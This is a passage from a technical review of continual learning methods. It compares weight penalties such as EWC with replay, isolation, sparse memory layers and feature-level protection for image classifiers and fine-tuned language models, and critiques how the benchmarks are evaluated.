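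Without the task label, replay scores highest on both datasets, followed by Learning without Forgetting. The weight penalties still help a little in the domain-incremental setting, but in the class-incremental setting they score within about a point of plain training, even on the digits.

### Why penalties fail when old and new classes must be told apart

Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, with one output for each of the four digits. A penalty can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns to tell 6 from 7, but neither task teaches it to tell 1 from 7, because those digits never appear in the same task. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this is why penalties fail.

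Training on the new digits also biases the output layer towards them. For a single image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is

$$p_k - y_k$$

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every image in the second task is a 6 or a 7, so y_k is always 0 for the two old digits. Their gradients are never negative, which means that training on these images only ever pushes their logits down.

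For example, an image of a 7 might at first get a logit of 4 for the digit 1 and 0 for each of the other three digits, so the network gives the digit 1 a probability of 95%. The gradient is 0.95 for the logit of 1 and −0.98 for the logit of 7, so a training step strongly lowers the first and raises the second. Images of 1s share many features with images of 7s, so their logits shift too. Suppose that, on an image of a 1, the logits for the old digits fall by 4 and the logit for 7 rises by 4.

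| Image of a 1 | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Logit for 7 | Best of all classes | Best of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second task | −4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The network still separates 0 from 1 by the same margin, but it now classifies the image as a 7. The results in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) fit this account. Farquhar and Gal trained networks on Split MNIST with one shared output layer. When the networks had to choose among all ten digits, EWC retained only the latest pair, as did variational continual learning, a Bayesian relative of EWC that stores an uncertainty for every weight. Every method succeeded when the test used only the two outputs for the image's own task.

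A penalty that exactly reproduced the old loss could prevent the error, because raising the logit for 7 raises the loss on an old image of a 1. EWC's penalty misses this effect because it estimates each weight's importance with a Fisher value, which for a weight feeding output k is the average of p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared input. At the end of the first task the network gives 7 almost no probability, so the weights feeding that output have Fisher values near zero and can move freely. If the output does not exist yet, its weights have no importance at all.

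Making the penalty stronger does not solve this problem. Farquhar and Gal multiplied the penalty in variational continual learning by 10, 100 and 1,000 and saw no significant improvement. They concluded that the penalty probably pulls too weakly and in the wrong direction.

EWC does not always fail on class-incremental tests, however. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* includes one on ten permutations of MNIST, with 100 classes in all. EWC scored 26.3% when the network added outputs as new classes arrived, and 92.0% when it trained all 100 outputs from the start. In the second case, training on early images could lower the outputs for later classes. The later images looked so different that raising those outputs for them probably did little harm to accuracy on the early ones. On Split MNIST, where a 7 can look like a 1, EWC scored 19.8% either way.

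Replay solves the problem directly, because old and new classes appear in the same loss. In the 2019 experiments by van de Ven and Tolias, replay beat every weight penalty in the class-incremental setting, even with only one stored image per class.

Van de Ven and colleagues avoided using old data or a joint loss by training a small generative model for each class on only that class's images. The system chose the class whose model gave the test image the highest probability. This isolates parameters by class instead of by task, so it needs no task label. It scored 93.8% on the digits and 46.8% on the photographs, three points below joint training. The models together used up to three times as many parameters as the ordinary classifier, and on the photographs they relied on the frozen features.

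### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Farquhar and Gal argue that the usual tests made weight penalties look better than they were. They list five conditions for a convincing test:

- later tasks resemble earlier ones
- all tasks share an output layer
- the system receives no task label at test time
- it cannot freely retrain on old tasks
- there are more than two tasks.

In 2018, according to them, nobody had shown a weight penalty performing well under all five.

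Permuted MNIST fails the first condition because its scrambled digits look like nothing the network has seen, whereas new situations in the real world tend to look confusingly like old ones. Farquhar and Gal measured the entropy of a network's predictions early in training on a second task. It averaged 0.453 when the second task was a permutation, but only 0.003 when the network moved from the first five digits to the last five, so in that case the network was almost certain of its mostly wrong answers. Confident errors produce large gradients in the output layer, which can overwhelm the penalty. The permuted images produced smaller gradients, so the penalty kept more influence over training.

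Van de Ven and Tolias tested the same methods on both benchmarks, with a larger network for the permuted images.

| Method | Split MNIST, domain | Permuted MNIST, domain | Split MNIST, class | Permuted MNIST, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 59.2% | 78.5% | 19.9% | 17.3% |
| EWC | 64.0% | 94.3% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 65.4% | 95.3% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 71.5% | 72.6% | 23.9% | 22.6% |
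| Ceiling | 98.4% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.6% |

In the domain-incremental setting, EWC closes 83% of the gap between floor and ceiling on Permuted MNIST but only 12% on Split MNIST. Learning without Forgetting beats both penalties on Split MNIST but does worse than plain training on Permuted MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute its poor result on Permuted MNIST to the random permutations, which leave the new images unrelated to the old. If a paper reports only one of these benchmarks, its ranking of the methods could therefore depend on which one it uses.

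*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that Permuted MNIST is also an unusual problem for Bayesian inference, so success on it is weak evidence that the approximations behind methods such as EWC are good.

Farquhar and Gal also criticise the use of separate heads, which hides the confusion between the digits 1 and 7 because the network never has to choose between them.

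Van de Ven and colleagues point out that some real problems come with a task label, as when a musician knows which instrument they are holding. In their view, the task-incremental test seems easy only because the usual baseline, plain training, is too weak. Training a separate network for each task gives a stricter baseline, which makes the test a useful measure of transfer between tasks. Of the eight other methods they tested with labels on Split CIFAR-100, only Learning without Forgetting and a form of replay that generates internal features beat the separate networks. EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and gating did not.

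Gating might have done better if combined with a penalty. On Permuted MNIST with task labels, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.7% accuracy for EWC with separate heads and 96.9% for EWC with gating, which uses the task label in the hidden layers. Synaptic Intelligence gained almost as much from gating. For permuted images, knowing the task is probably more useful near the input than at the output.

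### Simple baselines and the tuning of λ

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* questions whether the penalties beat simple alternatives. It used the same network for every method and searched for the best penalty strength. The table gives final accuracy on Split MNIST. SGD is gradient descent without Adam's separate scaling for each weight. The replay buffer had room for about 1,100 images, which take up as much memory as online EWC's anchors and importances.

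| Method | Task | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Adam | 93.5% | 55.2% | 19.7% |
| Plain training, SGD | 98.0% | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Uniform penalty | 98.2% | 66.0% | 22.5% |
| EWC | 97.7% | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 98.6% | 64.8% | 19.7% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 99.2% | 68.6% | 19.5% |
| Replay, equal memory | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.8% |

Changing the optimiser helped as much as adding EWC, and a uniform penalty did at least as well as one weighted by the Fisher information. The replay result is the strongest evidence against the penalties. Without labels, they are much less accurate than replay, and they have no memory advantage to make up for this when a system is allowed to keep old images.

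The EWC result may partly reflect tuning. Van de Ven and Tolias obtained 98.6% for EWC with labels, against a floor of 87.2% for plain training, and say that some other studies found EWC weaker because they searched too narrow a range of λ. The best values in their own tests were several orders of magnitude larger than usual, probably because the network learns each pair of digits so well that its Fisher values become tiny. Their floor was probably lower because they trained for 2,000 steps per task, compared with roughly 375 in the other study, so plain training had more time to overwrite old tasks.

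*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* also shows that a penalty with a badly chosen strength, λ, can be worse than no penalty. Its longest test has 78 two-class tasks built from five image datasets, with labels. In a convolutional network, plain training with Adam ended at 60.7%, while online EWC reached 79.6% with the best λ tried and 54.6% with the worst. Adagrad, an older optimiser, reached 73.5% without any search. It takes smaller steps for weights that have had large gradients in the past, which makes it a crude measure of each weight's importance.

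Researchers usually choose λ by running the whole sequence of tasks with several values and keeping the one with the best average accuracy. This is a problem because it requires data from every task, including tasks whose data the system should have discarded and tasks it has not met yet. Van de Ven and Tolias argue that using separate validation data doesn't solve this, because that data still comes from tasks the system should no longer be able to revisit. Even so, they chose their own settings on the test images of all tasks, then trained 20 more times with the chosen values. They say this gave the methods competing with generative replay, the approach they favoured, the best possible chance.

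That defence works for their main negative result. If a penalty fails in the class-incremental setting even with a λ chosen on the test images, a better tuning rule is unlikely to make it work. The high scores with task labels are less reliable, because a deployed system would have to choose λ before seeing the later tasks.

### A 2026 comparison with hybrid methods

SPARS, which freezes the most important weights and penalises changes to their neighbours, appeared in 2026 with a comparison across many more methods. Aldaajani and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20 classes each.

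The competing methods below include two isolation methods, Winning SubNetworks and IBM, which both use task-specific masks. DER replays stored images along with the network's earlier outputs for them. DGM generates imitation images instead. EDD is another hybrid, with one memory for shared features and one for task-specific features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, task | Tiny ImageNet, task | CIFAR-10, class | Tiny ImageNet, class |
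|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC | 68.3% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 7.6% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 68.1% | 36.3% | 19.5% | 6.6% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | – | 45.1% | – | 27.8% |
| Winning SubNetworks | – | 49.4% | – | – |
| IBM | – | 52.4% | – | – |
| DER | 93.4% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 17.8% |
| DGM | 89.9% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 28.5% |
| EDD | – | – | 55.1% | 30.1% |
| SPARS | 89.4% | 61.6% | 59.3% | 36.1% |
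| Joint training | 98.5% | 82.1% | 92.0% | 59.5% |

Aldaajani and colleagues copied the baseline scores from several earlier papers and did not rerun the methods. The 26-point gap between Memory Aware Synapses and online EWC, for example, comes from comparing results in two different papers. If the scores are taken at face value, SPARS leads on Tiny ImageNet in both settings without storing any images, while replay leads on CIFAR-10.

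The table also seems to mix two measures. Aldaajani and colleagues label every score as average incremental accuracy, which is the accuracy on all tasks so far, measured after each task and averaged over the sequence. On CIFAR-10, a network that classified the latest two classes perfectly and forgot all the others would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% after the five tasks. Its average incremental accuracy would be 46% and its final accuracy 20%. Online EWC's 19.5% is therefore almost certainly a final accuracy, and SPARS's 59.3% should be compared with a baseline nearer 46% than 20%.

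On Tiny ImageNet, a network that learned each new task to 70% and forgot the rest would average about 20%, whereas the table lists 7.6% for online EWC. SPARS's 36.1% is well above 20%, so it retains something from earlier tasks, but its advantage over the penalties is much smaller than the difference in the listed scores.

The results provide little evidence on whether combining isolation with a penalty helps, because at the setting used for the main results, the penalty's gradient was only about 0.001% of the gradient from the new task's loss. In a version with fewer frozen weights, removing the penalty hardly changed accuracy.

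The choice of classifier mattered far more. In the class-incremental tests, SPARS discards the trained output layer, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, and picks the class whose distribution best fits the image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost 18 points higher when each class had its own distribution shape than when all classes shared one. Like the separate generative models, this classifier can compare classes that never appeared in the same loss. Aldaajani and colleagues did not report the score of an unprotected network with the same classifier, a comparison that would show how much freezing and penalising weights adds.

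## Protecting the abilities of pretrained language models

Someone who fine-tunes a pretrained language model on medical exams usually wants it to keep its ability to write code, summarise text and answer questions. The methods described so far mostly protect a known list of tasks, and EWC can measure importance on each task's data before the data is deleted. There is no such list for general ability, and the pretraining data is often private and in any case too large to run through the model again. Researchers therefore estimate importance on a substitute sample, such as a set of programming problems or ordinary web text. If the sample contains only Python, a weight that matters only for French gets an importance near zero and so seems free to change.

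The other difference is size. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) puts the storage for EWC's anchors and importances at 216 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of a model with 27 billion weights.

### Why weight penalties are rare

*Beyond Static Models* lists 18 representative methods for continual fine-tuning of language models. Thirteen change the architecture, mostly by adding small modules, and only one uses a weight penalty, which it combines with replay. The survey gives three reasons why weight penalties are rare. First, estimating importance requires statistics for every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources when there are billions of weights. Second, most fine-tuning now trains only a small added module and freezes the original weights, which provides much of the protection a penalty would give. Third, a penalty relies on the same weights staying important,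 which is doubtful in a large network that can reach the same performance with many different combinations of weights.

The memory argument is the weakest of the three, because Adam also stores two extra numbers per weight, so full fine-tuning with Adam already needs a similar amount of extra memory. The survey still recommends penalties, but inside added modules. *CP-MoE* (2026) does this in a model with several low-rank modules, called experts. It estimates how important each weight is to a new task and adds these estimates to each expert's running total, adding more for the experts that resemble the task most. The penalty then applies only to the experts' weights.

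### Interference inside an added module

Low-rank adaptation trains two thin matrices beside each frozen one, and removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly. It doesn't preserve the model's behaviour while the added matrices are in use, because every input passes through both them and the frozen weights. Training the same added matrices on several tasks in turn can also overwrite what they learned from earlier tasks, as in any other network.

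The low-rank form can make this worse. In the first example of forgetting, task A required an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B required 3 for (1, 0). Suppose the frozen weights contribute nothing and a rank-1 module supplies the output b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂). Training on A could end with b, a₁ and a₂ all equal to 1. Gradient descent on B with very small steps then raises a₁ and b to 1.73 each, since their product has to be 3. The output on task A becomes 1.73 × (1.73 + 1) = 4.73, compared with 4 for two ordinary weights. The difference arises because b multiplies both inputs, so training on B also changes the response to x₂, even though x₂ is 0 in that task.

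A sparse adapter avoids this coupling by changing selected weights individually. In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), a low-rank adapter learned a text version of MNIST slightly better than a sparse one (99.5% versus 98.4%) but seemed to forget significantly more.

Ning and colleagues measured interference in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights, by training one low-rank module on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark. By the end, the model kept on average 69% of the score it had reached on each task just after learning it. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, examined which weights were involved. When they trained separate copies of a model on summarising and on completing code, the most important weights for the two tasks overlapped little. The overlap was larger when they trained one copy on both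 tasks in turn, so learning the second task had probably changed weights that the first one needed.

Using a separate module for each task reduces the problem. O-LoRA freezes each module after its task and adds a loss term that pushes the next one towards directions the earlier ones do not use. In tests by Ning and colleagues, it finished TRACE with an average score of 62.7%, compared with 37.9% for the single module. Extra parameters do not explain the difference, because the eight modules of rank 32 have the same total rank as the single module, 256. About a third of the lead came from learning each task better initially. However, the tasks share less of what they learn. SAPT, another method in the survey, combines the modules with an attention mechanism, on the grounds that keeping them orthogonal does not help one task benefit from another.

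### Penalties and scaled updates

In *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics, using a weight penalty to protect its ability to program in Python. They measured each parameter's importance as in Memory Aware Synapses, averaging over the tokens of the answer.

| Fine-tuning | Python problems | Maths problems |
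|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 6.1% |
| No penalty | 18.8% | 42.0% |
| Penalty, six values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000 | 0% | 1.3% to 2.6% |

Every value of λ destroyed both abilities, which suggests that training diverged. Under the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity, a very weak penalty should give nearly the same result as plain fine-tuning, and a very strong one should leave the model close to where it started. The importances may have been so large that even λ = 0.01 pushed weights past their anchors at every step. The obvious next step would be to rescale the importances or try a much smaller λ. Suresh and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and conclude that the two parts of the loss need better balancing.

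In the same paper, a related penalty worked on text classifiers. The method divided each weight's old importance by the sum of its old and new importances, and relaxed the penalty where this ratio was low. On statements from counselling conversations in six domains, it scored 50.5, against 45.3 for plain sequential training and 54.7 for joint training. The test on Llama used only the old importances.

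Liu and colleagues report gains from importance on language models, with a design that has no penalty at all. They trace each prediction backwards and divide the credit for it among the weights. Suppose a unit receives inputs of 2 and 4 through weights of 3 and 1, so that its output is 10. The first connection supplied 6 of the 10, so it gets 60% of the unit's credit, half for the weight and half for the input. After averaging and rescaling, each weight has an importance between 0 and 1 for each task. On a new task, the method multiplies the weight's gradient by

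$$1 - \max_{\tau<t} R_\tau$$

where R_τ is the weight's importance on earlier task τ.

This factor can only shrink an update, so it cannot cause the kind of divergence that Suresh and colleagues saw, and there is no λ to choose. But without an anchor, even a weight with an importance of 0.9 can eventually drift a long way. With Adam, the factor would have to scale the finished update instead of the gradient, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which nearly cancels out any constant nonzero factor.

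The two studies also differ in what they protect. Suresh and colleagues tried to preserve an ability learned in pretraining, whereas Liu and colleagues protected earlier fine-tuning tasks. They had used the data from those tasks to train a separate model and measure importance. Liu and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about general ability.

On seven TRACE tasks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 42.0% with scaled gradients, compared with 36.5% for plain sequential training, 33.4% for replay and 22.7% for EWC. The baselines look weak, since replay normally helps but here did worse than no protection. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ten other tasks, EWC scored 0.24% on the last one, where plain training scored 10.6%. The model had only just trained on that task, so forgetting can't be the main problem; EWC kept it from learning the task in the first place. Liu and colleagues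 blame poor Fisher estimates, but an excessive penalty weight λ would produce the same result.

EWC can behave quite normally in a large model. Ning and colleagues applied it to a low-rank module in Gemma-2 and tried four penalty strengths on validation data from TRACE.

| λ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score after all tasks | 51.2% | 55.4% | 49.8% | 36.0% |

With the penalty strength λ set to 100, EWC scored 52.4% on the test data, well above the 37.9% of unprotected training. With λ = 10,000, the model kept 99% of what it learned but learned much less, as expected from an overly strong penalty. Wiest found that EWC made almost no difference on TRACE. EWC has therefore helped a lot, made almost no difference and done serious harm on the same benchmark. The models and training set-ups differed, but a method whose results vary this much is at least very sensitive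 to how people implement and tune it.

### Freezing one weight in a hundred

In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) froze the most important weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained the rest. They trained the models in stages on five datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, instructions and conversation. They first ran a short trial on each task to choose a fixed mask.

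The table shows Llama-3-8B's scores as the mask grew. The average covers all five datasets on a scale from 0 to 10. The conversation task came late in the sequence, so its score is a good indicator of how well the model could still learn.

| Share of weights frozen | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask, average | 7.59 | 7.68 | 7.42 | 7.12 |
| Fixed mask, conversation | 8.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
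| Updated mask, conversation | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Sequential training with no mask averaged 7.44, so a fixed mask of 2% did not help and one of 5% made results worse. This is surprising because PackNet can freeze a quarter of a network and still learn new tasks well. A likely reason is that the trial runs covered every task, including those still to come, so the mask would freeze the weights that later tasks most needed to change.

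Lin and colleagues have a different explanation, that the set of important weights changes during training. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and chooses a new top 1% every 500 steps. It also rescales these scores within each layer before ranking them, because gradients are larger in some layers than in others. The method raised the average from 7.68 to 7.98, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. About half of the gain came from the rescaling, since adding it to a fixed mask was enough to reach 7.82.

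The mask of protected weights drifted less than the paper suggests. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between the first and last masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap fell to 44.7%, and they conclude that more than half of the originally protected weights had been replaced. But if the two masks are the same size, an overlap of 44.7% means that only 38% had been replaced. The mask changed most in the upper layers.

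It is also unclear whether the drift reflects the change of task or a change in which weights matter for a given ability. The running average covers roughly the last hundred steps, so soon after training switches from mathematics to code, it reflects code. The most important weights for any two of the first three tasks overlapped by only 28% to 42%, so a mask that followed the current task would change about as much as this one did. Importance for a single ability might drift far less.

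A mask that follows the current task may also protect old ones, because weights that matter for the current task tend to have mattered for earlier ones. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding small random changes to a sample of weights and measuring the effect on an old task's loss. Throughout training, the effect correlated with the current importance scores at 0.72 to 0.75. However, updating the mask reduced forgetting only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.7% of the original scores. Better learning of new tasks probably accounts for more of the gain.

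The baseline of training on all five datasets mixed together scored 7.32, lower than training on them in sequence without protection. This is a reason for caution, because mixed training is usually the upper bound.

### Sparse memory layers

Another approach is to build the model so that each piece of text uses very few of its weights. A memory layer holds a large table of slots, each with a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each token, the layer compares the current activity with the keys, picks the slots that match best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) put one memory layer with a million slots into a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each token, the layer read 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups.

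Training every slot that a new text reads still causes forgetting, because some slots do general work such as predicting grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses heavily and other text seldom uses. It borrows a score from document search called TF-IDF, which ranks a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. For slot i, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

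where c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads the slot, |B| is the number of background batches and n(i) is the number of those that read it at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches of web text. Suppose a slot accounts for 10% of the reads in the current batch but every background batch also reads it. Its score is 0.1 × log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot with 4% of the reads that appears in only nine background batches scores 0.04 × log(1001/10) = 0.18. Training then changes the values of the top 500 slots and leaves everything else frozen.

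The background batches stand in for the pretraining data, and the system only has to store the number of batches in which the model read each slot. When the background batches came from the same quiz questions as the new facts, the model forgot considerably more, because the score no longer reflected which slots the model needed for other kinds of text.

In their main test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 quiz facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 11% with sparse memory, 71% with low-rank adaptation and 89% with full fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. It also had the best balance of learning and forgetting when they varied the learning rates and the number of trainable weights for all three methods, so a single poorly chosen setting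 does not explain the gap.

The comparison was not entirely even. The sparse method used plain gradient descent while the other two methods used a version of Adam, although the sparse method also forgot less when all three used Adam. The memory model needed its memory layer from pretraining onwards, and it started with better factual knowledge than the ordinary model. Because the background counts never change, the method also gives no special protection to facts learned during fine-tuning, and a later fact can overwrite an earlier one if both use the same slots.

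*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence and found that a model could stop using a fact in its answers while still showing a trace of it in the probabilities it assigned, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the fact is gone. Varied training examples helped models use a new fact in unfamiliar questions more than repetition did, which supports using paraphrases.

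In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers beside three of the existing layers of an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained the memory layers briefly on general conversations, then on medical exam questions, updating 512 slots per memory layer at each step of this second stage. Perplexity, in the third column, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

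| Method | Medical exam | Perplexity | General quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory, new selection rule | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse memory forgot almost nothing but gained only 2.5 points on the exam, about half as much as the other methods. With the original TF-IDF rule, the model learned almost nothing. The new rule compares a slot's share of reads in the current batch with its share in the background, so it accounts for how often the model reads the slot on background text, not just whether it does. But TF-IDF reached 36.9% when training could adjust how strongly the memory contributed to each layer, so the rule was not the only thing limiting learning.

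Gupta and colleagues did not test whether low-rank adaptation would also cause little forgetting if they stopped training after a gain of 2.5 points. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the low forgetting comes from sparse updates and how much from learning less.

### Features instead of weights

According to Ning and colleagues, weight penalties have a deeper problem than tuning, because a single weight is the wrong thing to protect. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit helps represent many unrelated concepts. A penalty that protects a weight for one concept therefore also restricts every other concept that uses that weight.

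Their alternative relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to one concept. The dictionary stays fixed and serves only to measure what training changes. For feature i, let d_i be the average change in its activity on the new task's text compared with the original model, and let m_i, between 0 and 1, be how much the new task uses it. Without old data, the method minimises

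$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i (1-m_i)\max(0,\, d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2$$

where n is the number of features and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty applies when a feature that the task doesn't use changes by more than ε_s. The second applies when a feature that the task does use changes too little, which discourages the model from avoiding forgetting by learning nothing.

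Like Learning without Forgetting, this version checks the model only on new text, so it can miss damage to old abilities. For example, if the new text consists of medical questions, a feature for French may be inactive both before and after training. Its measured change is then zero, even if the model's French has got worse. A second version stores 200 text sequences from each old task and keeps all features stable on those sequences.

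The table gives final average scores, with standard deviations over three runs. MedCL is a series of ten biomedical tasks.

| Method | TRACE, Gemma-2 | MedCL, Gemma-2 | TRACE, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.9 ± 3.2 | 48.2 ± 1.0 | 55.6 ± 1.5 |
| EWC | 52.4 ± 1.6 | 47.7 ± 2.1 | 56.4 ± 0.2 |
| Features, no old data | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 50.1 ± 2.3 | 57.5 ± 0.6 |
| Features, stored text | 55.9 ± 0.9 | 62.0 ± 0.9 | 60.1 ± 0.4 |
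| O-LoRA | 62.7 ± 0.8 | 50.9 ± 1.1 | 60.2 ± 0.5 |

The data-free version of feature protection beat EWC in all three settings, but only by one to two and a half points. On the TRACE validation data, with one run per setting, EWC's best score was slightly higher (55.4% versus 54.9%). O-LoRA did better than the data-free version every time. The most impressive result, 62.0% on MedCL, came from a version that stores old text, and Ning and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary replay on MedCL.

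An ablation that removed parts of the loss raises more doubt about the explanation. With only the penalty that protects unused features, which is the counterpart of EWC, the method scored 48.0% on TRACE in a single run, below EWC's average. The method beat EWC only with the second penalty, which makes the task's own features change. So its small advantage may come more from encouraging those features to change than from protecting features instead of weights.

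Ning and colleagues also tested directly whether weights are less selective than features. They picked the 5% of features and the 5% of neurons most relevant to each of two tasks, and trained a simple classifier to identify each unit's task from its effect on the model. The classifier scored about 0.87 for features and 0.50 for neurons, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another test, they estimated how much protecting one task would restrict the other task's features, relative to the protected task's own. The ratio was 0.43 to 0.61 for features and 0.91 to 0.96 for neurons, where 1 means no selectivity.

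Both results fit the claim, but neither test examines individual weights, which are what EWC protects. The first test also ranked features by activity and neurons by Fisher information, so part of the difference between them could come from the ranking method. In the second test, the outputs of hundreds of neurons together cover a large part of the space in which features lie, so they would overlap with almost any feature, whichever task it served.

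The savings in storage are clearer. The data-free version needs a 197-kilobyte list for each task, while EWC needed 6.5 gigabytes for its anchor and importances, although a single running penalty would keep that figure constant as tasks are added. The method also needs an existing feature dictionary, which takes up about 0.7 gigabytes. For Llama, the public dictionaries captured only about 57% of the variation in the model's activity, so the team had to train its own.

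To find out whether features are the better unit, someone would have to apply the same two penalties to neurons or random directions and compare the scores.
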